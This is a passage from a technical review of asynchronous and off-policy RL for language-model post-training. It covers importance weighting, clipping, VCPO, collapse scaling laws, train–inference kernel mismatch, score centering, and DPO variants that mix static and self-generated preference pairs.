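The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, equals the number of responses $B$ when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single response has nearly all the weight. Eight responses with weights 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give $17^2/107 \approx 2.7$, so the gradient is about as noisy as one from fewer than three equally weighted responses.

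*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a drop in effective sample size is an early sign of collapse. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on competition math with a lag of up to 10 updates, the effective sample size fell first. Then the KL divergence between the generator and the learner rose sharply, and accuracy dropped sharply. The same happened with a smaller model on grade-school math.

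### Clipping, truncating and masking

The simplest remedy is to limit the weights. PPO does this by maximizing, for each token with advantage $A$,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the band with the nearest limit. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the constant in Adam.) Once the clipped term applies, changing the token's probability no longer changes the objective, so the token contributes no gradient. Truncation instead replaces the ratio with $\min(\rho_t, c)$, so the token still contributes, but never with a weight above $c$. Masking removes any token or response whose ratio is outside a chosen range.

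The table shows the weight each rule gives a token's gradient, leaving out the size and sign of the token's advantage. It uses $\epsilon = 0.2$, $c = 2$ and a mask that accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio | No limit | PPO, positive advantage | PPO, negative advantage | Truncation | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

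The 3 under negative advantages shows a gap in PPO's protection against large ratios. If a token has become much more likely and turns out to be bad, PPO multiplies the update that lowers its probability by the full ratio, however large. Ordinary GRPO uses the same rule, which is why *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) excludes it from the convergence analysis.

Every limit on the weights also introduces a bias, because the derivation only holds for the exact weight. In He and colleagues' analysis, the error depends on the size of the gradient estimates and on the square of their bias. Once a rule limits the size, older data increase the error through the bias, because more of the weights exceed the limit. Their own rule is designed to trim less. It multiplies the weights of all responses to one prompt by $\min(1, (1+\epsilon)/\bar{w})$, where $\bar{w}$ is their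 average weight. Four responses with weights 3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 average 1, so the rule doesn't change them, whereas a limit on individual weights would cut the first. The expected weight is always 1, so large groups rarely need trimming. This keeps the bias low, but the effective sample size of those four responses is only 1.7.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, no clipping or masking rule prevented training from collapsing on its own. Truncating the weight of the whole response at 8 delayed collapse the longest. The earlier example of eight responses suggests why such a high limit gives little protection. Cutting the weight of 10 to 8 raises the effective sample size only from 2.7 to 3.2. Cutting the weight to 2 would raise the effective sample size to 7.4, but would add much more bias.

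### Moving the center of the trust region

PPO uses the same ratio to correct for the model version that wrote the response and to limit how far an update can move the policy. These purposes conflict when the data is old. A token's ratio may already be outside the clipping range before the learner has trained on the response, so the token contributes nothing to the update.

Decoupled PPO separates the two by introducing a recent snapshot of the learner, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. For each token it maximizes

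$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}A,\; \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\right)A\right).$$

The factor in front corrects for the age of the data, and the clipping only limits movement away from the snapshot. Suppose the generator gave a good token a probability of 0.10, the snapshot gives it 0.20 and the current policy gives it 0.21. In ordinary PPO, the ratio is 2.1, which is far outside the clipping band, so the gradient is zero. In decoupled PPO, the ratio to the snapshot is only 1.05, so the token still contributes to the gradient, with a weight of 2 × 1.05 = 2.1.

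*AReaL* (2025) made this approach common in asynchronous training. Computing the snapshot's probabilities takes extra time, so Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, approximate them to try to save that time. Decoupled PPO's results depend heavily on the task. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods on tasks where a model acts over many turns. On a simulated shopping site, decoupled PPO scored 74.8%, while truncated token weights scored 0% and unlimited ones 41%, with very large differences between runs. On BabyAI, a navigation game, decoupled PPO scored only 1.8%.

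### Smaller steps for less reliable batches

Instead of changing individual weights, the learner can take a smaller step whenever the weights are very uneven. Developers who use Adam often raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, because a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient. Huang and colleagues apply this rule in their method, VCPO (variance-controlled policy optimization), but treat the effective sample size as the real batch size. If $e = \mathrm{ESS}/B$, and $e_0$ is the same quantity measured on fresh responses, the learning rate becomes

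$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{e/e_0}.$$

For the eight responses above, $e = 2.7/8 \approx 0.34$. With $e_0 = 1$, the learner takes a step 58% as large as usual. VCPO also truncates the weights at 8, but it calculates the effective sample size from the original weights, so truncation can't hide a low value.

The second part of VCPO replaces GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, with the one that makes the weighted gradient least noisy,

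$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, \lVert g_i \rVert^2\, R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\, \lVert g_i \rVert^2},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability. If the eight gradients are equally large, the response with weight 10 determines 100/107, or 93%, of the baseline. Its own advantage is then close to zero, so it can no longer dominate the update. Calculating this baseline adds about 19% to the time of a training step.

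The table compares VCPO with synchronous training of the same 7-billion-parameter model. All three tasks use rewards that a program can check.

| Task | Lag limit | Synchronous | VCPO | Synchronous GPU hours | VCPO GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

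Training with truncated weights alone became unstable in all three settings. In a further stress test, VCPO remained stable with a lag limit of 128, although a limit of 10 was enough for the full speedup. The largest speedup, 2.5 times on AIME, came partly from needing fewer updates (220 instead of 300). Per update, VCPO was about 1.8 times as fast.

### How lag and learning rate cause collapse together

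VCPO's success suggests that the size of the steps matters as much as the age of the data. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how the two interact. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition math problems, using ordinary GRPO without any further correction for lag. They combined three refresh intervals $s$ with four constant learning rates $\eta$ and recorded when the reward collapsed. Both models gave the same results:

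| Refresh interval | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\eta = 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 8$ | 32 updates | 64 updates | Stable | Stable |
| $s = 16$ | 32 updates | 64 updates | 160 updates | Stable |
| $s = 32$ | 32 updates | 64 updates | 160 updates | 320 updates |

Two patterns fit the table. Whether a run collapses depends on the product $s\eta$. Every run with $s\eta$ up to $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run with $s\eta$ of at least $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ collapsed. Doubling the refresh interval therefore means halving the learning rate. When an unstable run collapses, however, depends only on the learning rate:

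$$t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{3.2 \times 10^{-5}}{\eta}.$$

The first pattern makes sense because Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so $s\eta$ indicates how far the learner can move before the next refresh. Song and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the error from old data is at most proportional to this distance. They explain the second pattern with a simplified model in which the errors keep pushing the policy in one direction until it has moved so far that the loss is no longer reliable. In this model, that happens when the sum of the learning rates over all updates reaches a fixed value.

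A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. At $s = 32$, lowering the rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$ delayed the collapse from update 64 to update 320, and a developer who stopped at update 300 would have considered the run healthy. A slightly lower rate, $8 \times 10^{-8}$, was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Late collapses are also a reason for some caution about VCPO, whose runs in the table lasted 220 to 400 updates.

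The fit is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues could only record a collapse at a multiple of the refresh interval. Most settings had a single run, though three repeats of the 3-billion-parameter runs at $s = 32$ gave identical collapse times. The constants also differ between setups. Qwen3-8B, trained on other math problems, lasted twice as long at the same learning rate. Developers can use the relation to plan a small sweep, but they can't reuse its constants.

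### Different probabilities from the same weights

Even a response with a lag of 0 may not be exactly on-policy. The generator and the learner usually run different software, which can calculate different probabilities for the same token from identical weights. Computers round after every operation, so the order of a sum affects the result. In a 4-bit number format, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2 (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*). The generator processes a response one token at a time, while the learner processes all the tokens in parallel, so they add numbers in different orders. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) notes that this mismatch makes training off-policy even when the schedule is fully synchronous.

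Even a small difference between the two sets of probabilities can destabilize training. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a training run by the company Fireworks in which the KL divergence between them was only about 0.013, but clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. When Fireworks made the probabilities match exactly, clipping discarded no tokens and the run remained stable.

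One way to handle this mismatch is to treat it like lag. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed correcting it with truncated importance weights, using the probabilities that the generator recorded while generating the text, and several open-source training libraries have adopted the method. The other way is to remove the mismatch by aligning the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU.

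Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, argue that aligned kernels make the other safeguards unnecessary. They say unlimited token weights can correct for lag, which changes the probabilities smoothly, but can't remove kernel mismatch, which fluctuates. Their method, REINFORCE Zero, aligns the kernels and then uses token weights with no clipping and no rejected responses. It trained stably for 20,000 updates, far longer than the other tests described here. It ran with lags of 2 and 8 on math and still learned with a lag of 64 on tool use. Training steps were 2.40 times as fast as in synchronous training with the same aligned kernels. Aligning the kernels slows generation, by 8.7% in an earlier test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

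### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's approach needs neither importance weights nor matching software. They start from a case in which every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The average update is then zero if the responses come from the current policy, but not if they come from a slightly different one.

Suppose the learner gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, while the generator gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Each time A appears, the update raises A's logit (the raw number from which the model calculates A's probability) by 0.5, and each time B appears, it lowers A's logit by 0.5. The average change is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, so the learner moves toward the generator's probabilities even though the reward favors neither token.

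In general, let $g$ be the gradient of a token's log-probability under the learner, which statisticians call the score. The average update at a given point in a response splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\, g] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R,\, g)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

Only the second part depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The drift never ends, because the system keeps copying the learner's weights to the generator, whose probabilities are then off in the same way as before. With a fixed generator the drift would be harmless, since the learner would come to resemble the generator and stop drifting. Subtracting the group's average reward reduces the drift but doesn't eliminate it, because the expected advantage is still positive after a promising opening and negative after a mistake.

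Score centering subtracts the average score and uses $R\,(g - \mathbb{E}_\mu[g])$. In the example, the pushes become +0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, which average to zero when weighted by the generator's probabilities. Computing the average score requires the generator's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Storing them all for 1,024 long responses would take about 20 terabytes, so Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the learner. Their runs took at most 1% longer than without centering.

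To produce a large mismatch, they stored the generator's numbers at low precision while training a 30-billion-parameter model on math. With mild rounding, training was stable even without correction. With the coarsest rounding, training accuracy reached 30% with score centering, 12% with truncated importance weights, and less than 5% with every other method.

When a 0.6-billion-parameter model's generator lagged because it was refreshed only every 64 steps, however, score centering worked best in combination with truncated or masked importance weights. This is probably because the signal term still averages over what the old generator would write, which centering doesn't change.

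Bai and colleagues found two further weaknesses. The shortcut with 128 tokens did worse than estimating the average score from random draws in every comparison they ran, though their math comparisons had only one run per method. Marek and Ryabinin had found no drop in performance even with 32 tokens. Score centering also failed when the learner moved too far from the generator. Bai and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the KL divergence between the two, and replace the penalty's reference whenever they refresh the generator. BPO uses the generator as its reference for much the same reason. On math with a standard model, the penalty changed final accuracy by less than a point. On BabyAI, it raised the score to about 18%, which is still low but nearly ten times that of the best alternative.

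### Whether importance weights are enough

These results leave researchers disagreeing about whether importance weights are sufficient. Shen and colleagues hold that they are, once the software matches. Huang and colleagues accept that the weights are correct on average but consider them too noisy to use without smaller steps. Others argue that token weights, even when calculated precisely, leave out part of the problem.

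Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the last argument most directly in *COPC*. A token's advantage indicates how well the response turned out after that token, and the old policy wrote the rest of the response. Suppose the old policy often started proofs by induction but usually got them wrong. The token that begins the induction then has a negative advantage. If the current policy has learned to finish such proofs, the token is now a good choice, but its weight only reflects how much more or less likely the token has become. Hu and colleagues call this problem advantage staleness. To correct it, they estimate each advantage using a value model and clipped ratios for the later tokens. Their method beat the best other asynchronous method by 2.0 points on math with tools and 2.8 points on search, and removing the correction to the advantages made results worse on both.

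In principle, the weight of the whole response solves this problem, because the product includes the later tokens, but this weight can be extremely noisy. How much token weights leave out depends on the task. In a game, an early choice can lead to situations that the old policy never learned to use. This could explain why Bai and colleagues' penalty mattered much more in games than in math, although the models also differed.

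REINFORCE Zero is evidence against the stronger versions of this argument, since it learned with token weights at a lag of 64 on tool use, where later steps should matter a lot. However, Bai and colleagues saw extreme gradients and a score of 0.1% on BabyAI with unlimited token weights. Both findings could be right if mismatched software, rather than lag, causes most of the extreme weights. Running both methods on the same tasks, with and without aligned kernels, would test this explanation.

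### What carries over to preference training

Nearly all of these experiments used math, puzzles, games or tool use, with rewards computed by a program. The derivation of the importance weight works for any reward, including a reward model's score. Kernel mismatch affects the probabilities before the response receives a reward. Developers who use PPO or GRPO with a reward model therefore face the same two gaps.

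The weights should be less extreme in preference training, because the responses are usually shorter. As a rough guide, suppose that the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently, following a normal distribution with variance $v$. For a response of $n$ tokens and a large batch, the effective sample size is then about

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{B} \approx e^{-nv}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.05 per token ($v = 0.0025$), a batch of 50-token summaries keeps 88% of its effective size, and a batch of 500-token chat responses keeps 29%. At 5,000 tokens, a common length in math, a single response would dominate almost any batch. Chat and summarization also usually involve a single response rather than a long series of actions, so stale advantages should matter less than in games.

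Unlike the scores from a program with fixed scores, a reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, because only differences in reward matter in the Bradley-Terry model. Adding 5 to every score changes no preference, but it greatly increases the drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe, unless the loss subtracts a baseline or centers the scores.

It is also harder to tell whether a correction has worked in preference training than on math, where a collapse appears as a sudden drop in correct answers. A steady reward curve is weaker evidence of stability in preference training, because the policy may be exploiting the reward model. The limits in these papers, such as a lag of 64 or a particular value of $s\eta$, may not apply to a run with a reward model and a strong KL penalty. Huang and colleagues, for instance, left out the KL penalty because they found that it held back learning.

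Direct evidence from preference training is scarce. In summarization tests by Noukhovitch and colleagues, RLOO lost much more performance than online DPO as the responses got older, even with importance weights, which DPO does not need.

### Why DPO can tolerate older pairs

Consider two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and suppose that people prefer $y_1$ with probability $p$. Let $b$ be the bracket in the DPO loss, $\beta g(y_1) - \beta g(y_2)$, where $g$ again stands for the log-probability gained relative to the reference model. Over many judgments of this pair, the average loss is

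$$-p \log \sigma(b) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-b),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(b) = p$. If 80% of people prefer $y_1$, the best value of $b$ is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The formula doesn't include the probability that anyone would write these responses. A different generator would change how often the pair appears in the data, and so how much it counts, but the best value of $b$ would still be 1.39.

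If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty gives the best value of $b$ for every pair at once. At that policy, the average gradient from each pair is zero, so the average over any mixture of pairs is also zero, whether they come from the current policy, an earlier version or another model.

PPO and GRPO lack this property. At their optimum, individual responses still have nonzero gradients, which cancel out only if each response appears as often as the current policy would generate it. Older responses appear in different proportions, so their gradients don't cancel and the loss needs importance weights.

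A loss that uses scored responses can share DPO's advantage. The optimal policy satisfies the reward equation behind DPO for every response, so training can penalize the squared difference between the equation's two sides, wherever the response came from. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* uses this kind of loss for asynchronous training, and its tests include preference tuning, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. It reports gains in both speed and performance.

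DPO's guarantee requires full coverage, which means that every response the policy might write appears in the data and that chains of comparisons connect them all. If the data establish the reward differences between responses A and B and between B and C, the difference between A and C follows. If C appears in no pair, the loss can't rule out a policy like Q in the earlier example. A recent version of the policy writes much the same responses as the current one, so a moderate lag reduces coverage only a little, but a static dataset from other models may miss many of the responses the current policy might write.

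The argument also assumes that the policy can fit all the pairs. A real model can't fit them all equally well, and it favors the pairs that appear most often in training. With old data, much of its capacity may go to distinguishing between responses that it no longer generates. Moreover, most pairs have only one label, which amounts to setting $p$ to 1. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as $b$ grows, so $b$ has no finite best value unless the model generalizes from similar pairs.

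Finally, the optimum depends on the reference model. If developers refresh it $n$ times and train to the optimum each time, the policy ends up proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{n\, r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Five such rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ have the same optimum as one round with $\beta = 0.02$, a much weaker penalty. In a pipeline that refreshes the reference model together with the generator, the refresh schedule thus changes what DPO aims for, as well as the age of the pairs.

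### Weighting pairs by the current policy

Weighted preference optimization (WPO) tries to make the compromises in favor of responses that the model would still write. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, multiply the DPO loss on each pair by $w(y_w)\,w(y_l)$, where the weight of a response with $n$ tokens is

$$w(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

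The sum in the denominator, taken over the vocabulary, is the average probability of a token drawn from the policy at that point. Dividing by this sum adjusts for how predictable the text is. If the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.82, and the less likely token contributes a factor of only 0.12. If ten tokens are equally likely at 0.1 each, the denominator is 0.1 and every token contributes a factor of 1. The learner treats the weights as constants when it calculates the gradient, so it can't lower the loss just by making a pair less likely.

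WPO's weight differs from an importance weight in two ways. WPO doesn't divide by the probability under the version that wrote the response, which is often unknown for static data. It also takes the geometric mean of the per-token factors instead of their product, so a factor of 1.01 per token gives a weight of 1.01 at any length, rather than 145 at 500 tokens. The weights are therefore stable, but they don't reproduce the exact average over the current policy's responses.

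When coverage is full, positive weights don't change DPO's ideal solution, because the average gradient from each pair is already zero there. The weights matter when the model can't fit everything, because they give more influence to pairs whose responses the model is more likely to generate. Zhou and colleagues report that WPO beat DPO by up to 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. These gains come from datasets collected before training, so they don't establish how much the weights would help with pairs that are only tens of updates old. WPO also can't repair missing coverage, because it only reweights existing pairs.

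## Mixing a fixed dataset with fresh comparisons

A model can write responses that a static dataset lacks. Most developers already have a static dataset, often a free one, so they have to decide how to combine it with the model's own responses. They can pool pairs from both sources in one run, train on static pairs and use fresh samples only to limit drift, or train on one source after the other.

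### Pooling pairs from both sources

Li and Khashabi tested the simplest of these methods, SIMPLEMIX, which draws training pairs with equal probability from a public dataset and from the model's own responses, then applies the ordinary DPO loss. They started from two models with 8 billion parameters. Tulu-3-8B-SFT had been trained to follow instructions but had no preference training, while Meta had already done some preference training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting model wrote several responses to each prompt in the dataset, and a reward model with 27 billion parameters picked the best and the worst. The same reward model relabeled the public dataset's pairs so that all labels followed one standard. Every run made a single pass over the same number of pairs.

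The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, for two datasets. HelpSteer2 is another public collection of judged responses.

| Training | Tulu-3, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | Tulu-3, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.52 | 24.36 | 8.52 | 24.36 |
| Static pairs | 14.23 | 27.87 | 14.74 | 24.81 |
| Own pairs | 15.17 | 27.28 | 15.26 | 25.09 |
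| HyPO | 18.11 | 27.91 | 18.19 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 27.79 | 17.75 | 27.11 |
| SIMPLEMIX | 20.64 | 29.41 | 21.11 | 29.12 |

On UltraFeedback, the mixture beat the better single source by 5.5 points for Tulu-3 but only 1.5 for Llama-3.1. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so scores in this range have a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, and the Llama-3.1 gain could be due to chance. The evidence for Llama-3.1 is stronger on HelpSteer2, where the mixture gained 4.0 points.

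The paper's summary gives SIMPLEMIX an average gain of 6.03 points over training on a single source and 3.05 over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P. Those figures match the averages for Tulu-3 alone. For Llama-3.1, the same calculation gives 3.0 and 1.8. SIMPLEMIX also had the best average on eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense, but its lead was about one point at most.

DPO-Mix-P, a method by Shi and colleagues, mixes versions of the model instead of datasets. It samples from two blends of the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and the starting model $\pi_0$, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_0^{-1/2}$ and $\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_0^{1/2}$. If training has raised a response's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the two expressions equal about 0.28 and 0.14 before normalization. The first blend therefore goes further in the direction training has taken, and the second goes halfway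 back to the starting model. The method requires new sampling throughout training, but it did worse than training on SIMPLEMIX's stored pairs.

SIMPLEMIX never replaces the model's own pairs with newer ones. With 128 pairs per update, for example, one pass over 60,000 pairs would take about 470 updates, and the pairs would be around 234 updates old on average when used. Comparing static pairs with the model's own therefore mainly shows the effect of who wrote the responses, and much less that of freshness.

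Updating the model-generated half of the mixture during training might help further. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that, in the worst case, no method that samples only from the starting model can avoid the slow progress of learning from one fixed policy.

### Which tasks benefit from which source

Li and Khashabi sorted AlpacaEval's prompts by type and compared the two single-source versions of Llama-3.1. Training on the model's own pairs gave a win rate 5.72 points higher in math and 7.02 points higher in coding. Static pairs did better by 2.85 points in creative writing and 3.29 points in personal recommendations. The model trained on both was more balanced across the four types.

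They suggest that a model's own samples help when an answer is objectively right or wrong, while static data helps when people may reasonably like different answers. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, so they show more varied ways to write a story or recommend a film. Response length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the advantage of the model's own pairs didn't grow with longer responses.

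The evidence for the open-ended half of this claim is thin. A category with 80 prompts would have a sampling error of about 5 points, which is larger than either advantage of static data. Before the experiment, Li and Khashabi predicted only that the data source would make little difference on open-ended tasks, and their results fit that weaker claim just as well. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge throughout, so the math and coding scores measure which answers it preferred, not how many were correct.

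Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, found that regularly renewed responses beat a fixed set on both math and general instructions. But the starting model had generated their fixed set, so the set lacked the variety of UltraFeedback.

### Ratio, quality and variety

Li and Khashabi varied the proportions while keeping the total number of pairs fixed, and an equal split gave the best AlpacaEval score for both models. They note that earlier work on reinforcement learning outside language also found that an equal split worked best. The result suggests that each source has diminishing returns, because replacing half of a dataset from either source with pairs from the other raised the score.

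UltraFeedback contains responses from models as strong as GPT-4 and as weak as small open ones with 7 billion parameters. To find out which static pairs were worth keeping, Li and Khashabi trained Llama-3.1 on the top 10% to 50% of them, ranked in four ways:

- by quality, the total reward of the two responses
- by how probable the starting model found both responses
- by contrast, the difference in reward between the two
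- by dissimilarity, the distance between numerical representations of the two texts

Ranking by quality worked best at every size except 50%. Combining the best 40% of the static pairs, about 24,000, with an equal number of the model's own pairs then gave better results than the unfiltered mixture, which had more pairs in total.

Filtering doesn't always help. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) selected 10,000 pairs from a larger pool of public datasets using several published methods, whose criteria included length, quality and prompt variety. None did as well as training on 100,000 random pairs. At equal size, only their own rule, which combined high ratings with clear differences in score, was competitive with random selection on both benchmarks. A developer who filters a small dataset therefore risks losing more from its reduced size than they gain from its better quality.

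Static data might help simply because it adds variety. Li and Khashabi tried to get the same benefit from Llama-3.1 alone by sampling four responses per prompt in more varied ways. Raising the temperature, for example, makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often.

| Source of variety | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 26.94 | −9.44 |
| Temperature 2 | 26.77 | −10.56 |
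| Temperature 3 | 26.18 | −10.77 |
| Asking the model for a different response each time | 21.41 | −10.75 |
| SIMPLEMIX | 29.41 | −3.39 |

More variety made the results slightly worse, and asking for different responses left the model below its starting score of 24.36. Many of the varied responses were poor. The test rules out random variety as a substitute for static data, but it can't separate the effect of variety from that of quality, because the mixture also had a far higher average reward. UltraFeedback may help because its responses, written by other models, are both different and good.

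### Static pairs with a fresh KL penalty

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) is the remedy that Song and colleagues propose for drift in DPO. It uses fresh responses without judging them, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{static pairs}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

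The second term is the KL divergence from the reference model, measured on what the policy writes now. It separates policies P and Q in the earlier three-response example, which have the same DPO loss. Each training step works as follows:

1. The learner computes the DPO loss on a batch of static pairs.
2. The current policy writes a response to each of a batch of prompts from the dataset.
3. For each new response, the learner computes the log-ratio in the brackets and treats it as a fixed number.
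4. The update changes the log-probability of that response in proportion to minus $\lambda$ times the log-ratio, in addition to the DPO update.

A new response with a log-ratio of 2 is much more likely under the policy than under the reference model, so the update lowers its probability. If the log-ratio is −1, the update raises the response's probability, but half as strongly. The method needs no reward model or value model, but the policy has to generate text throughout training.

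Song and colleagues' theory requires a KL divergence below $2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest reward. Because $R$ isn't known in advance, they replace this strict limit with a penalty and tune its coefficient, $\lambda$. A penalty that is too strong would do harm. If the static data covered every response, DPO alone would have the right optimum, and the penalty would pull the policy away from it.

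Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the TL;DR summarization task, with three runs per method and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO cut the divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, and it improved the summaries. The lower divergence is the clearer result, since the win rates varied by about 2 points between runs in three of the four rows. When the researchers trained for five passes over the data instead of one, DPO diverged further from the reference model than HyPO did. HyPO's win rates were still below those earlier work reported for PPO, which also learns from judgments of fresh responses.

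For chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only its last four layers to reduce computation. The AlpacaEval score rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades two-turn conversations out of 10, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. The average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed with either method.

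In Li and Khashabi's independent test of HyPO on UltraFeedback, it beat static DPO by 3.9 points for Tulu-3 but made no difference for Llama-3.1. SIMPLEMIX scored higher than HyPO for both models. It uses a reward model to score the model's own responses, so the model also learns which of them are good. HyPO is useful mainly when a developer can generate text but has no judge they trust.

### Static data first, the model's own responses second

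Sun and colleagues tested which source should come first when the sources are used in sequence. They gave their five models two rounds of DPO, in all four possible orders. Their judge was PairRM, a small model that compares two responses. In rounds that used the model's own responses, the model generated them at the start of the round. The table shows the final AlpacaEval 2.0 scores.

| Round 1, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
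|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Static, own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Own, own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Sun and colleagues call the early stage, when variety matters most, "preference injection", and the later stage, when quality matters most, "preference fine-tuning". They describe the transition as gradual, although their method treats it as a switch.

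The evidence for training on static data first and a model's own responses second comes largely from Zephyr, the only model that moves from one stage to the other in these experiments. Zephyr scored 11 points higher with this order than with the reverse. Llama-3 did best on its own responses in both rounds, so using static data in the first round lowered its score by about 4 points. The other three models usually did better on static data in either round, but their scores stayed very low.

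Response length may account for some of Zephyr's early gain. Its average response on the benchmark grew from 824 characters to 1,903 after a round on the fixed dataset, but only to 1,278 after a round on its own responses. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but a model that starts with very short answers may still learn from other models' longer answers to cover a question more fully.

Sun and colleagues' test for choosing between the sources uses two of the model's responses and two static ones for each prompt, which gives the judge four comparisons to make. The table shows the model's share of wins, and a share above 0.5 favors its own responses. (A table caption in the paper defines the score as the static responses' share of wins, but the algorithm and the results fit only the model's share.)

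| Starting point | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| After a static round | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| After a round on own responses | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The rule picks the better source in 14 of these 15 cases. It fails for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. The score of 0.58 favors another such round, but that gained only 5.5 points, while training on static data gained 8.5. When Sun and colleagues compared the quality of the two sources with a correction for length, the model's responses won only 46% of the time, so a length-corrected version of the test might have made the right choice.

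The result depends on the static dataset and the judge as well as on the model. The same model can count as early-stage compared with a dataset of excellent responses and as late-stage compared with a mediocre one. Developers would need to repeat the test whenever they change the dataset or the judge, but it requires no training and takes far less compute than a trial run.

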